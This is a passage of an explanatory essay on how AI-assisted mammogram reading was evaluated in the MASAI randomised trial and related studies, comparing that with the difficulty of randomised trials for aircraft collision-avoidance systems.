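At the safety check, 30,464 mammograms in the AI group had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found only six cancers among them. Leaving these mammograms to the software would have removed about two thirds of the remaining readings. But radiologists also recall women who report symptoms such as a lump, and this accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls from the single-reading list. The software also failed to score 306 mammograms, which then went to ordinary double reading. An unsupervised system would need other ways to handle reported symptoms and unscored mammograms.

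A clinic can test AI alone under real conditions by running it silently. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology…*, describe an NHS service in Birmingham where AI read mammograms alongside the usual two readers for eight months. Silent testing exposes the software to a natural mix of cases without putting women at risk. It can't show how radiologists would respond to the AI's advice, and when only the AI would have recalled a woman, the clinic may not learn until later whether the AI was right.

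Testing radiologists and AI together matters because people may rely too much on software (*automation bias*). Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harm from this, since false positives didn't increase, but they warn that radiologists could become over-reliant as they grow used to the system. Enrolment lasted 20 months, which may be too short for over-reliance to appear.

### What random allocation adds

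Random allocation balances the groups, on average, for every characteristic that affects cancer, including unlisted ones, which would get no weight in a test set. The trial also measured radiologists at the cancer prevalence they normally face, when their decisions had the usual consequences for the women. Follow-up revealed many of the cancers that both the radiologists and the AI had missed. A test set can include such cancers only if someone has since found them.

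Larger non-randomised studies also found higher cancer detection with AI, as MASAI did. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark, the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 when the national programme introduced AI. These studies make it less likely that MASAI's result is specific to southwest Sweden, but differences between the women or radiologists in the groups compared could explain part of the gains.

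A trial can still fail to show that AI performs poorly in a small group of women. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see, was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. But a rarer feature, found in 1% of women, would occur in about 530 women in each trial arm, with about four cancers per arm. AI could miss half of those cancers and hardly change the overall result. The researchers didn't record race or ethnicity, so they can't compare results on that basis either.

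The trial used one scanner model, one AI system and one reading centre, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Less experienced readers might gain more from the AI, or follow its mistakes more often.

Software also changes faster than trials can be completed. MASAI began in 2021 with version 1.7 of Transpara, and its final results came out in January 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on them. These tests will show how the scores change, but not how radiologists would act on the new scores.

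### Why aviation can seldom randomise

MASAI's main result is based on about 175 interval cancers. Jet transports have about one mid-air collision every nine years, so testing a collision avoidance system on the same number of events would take about 1,500 years, or longer if the system prevented collisions.

Allocation is also harder for aircraft collision avoidance than it was in MASAI, where software could assign each mammogram separately and one woman's result didn't affect another's. An airliner has one certified collision avoidance system, and its crew train on that system. The system also coordinates with the one on the other aircraft, so two aircraft in an encounter can't be counted as separate trials.

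The ethics of a trial also differ between breast screening and air traffic control. Radiologists using double reading missed about a quarter of the cancers, so there was a realistic chance that the new method would be better, and a radiologist still checked every woman's mammogram. The researchers could also stop the trial if detection fell too far. An equivalent rule for a system that separates aircraft by itself might stop the trial only after a collision.

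Aviation researchers can run randomised trials when the outcome is common and a pilot remains in control. For example, an airline could randomly switch a runway detector's display on or off for each clear-weather approach and compare how closely crews follow the centreline. The trial would show how pilots use the display, but even 100,000 landings might not include one in which it guides an aircraft towards a taxiway.
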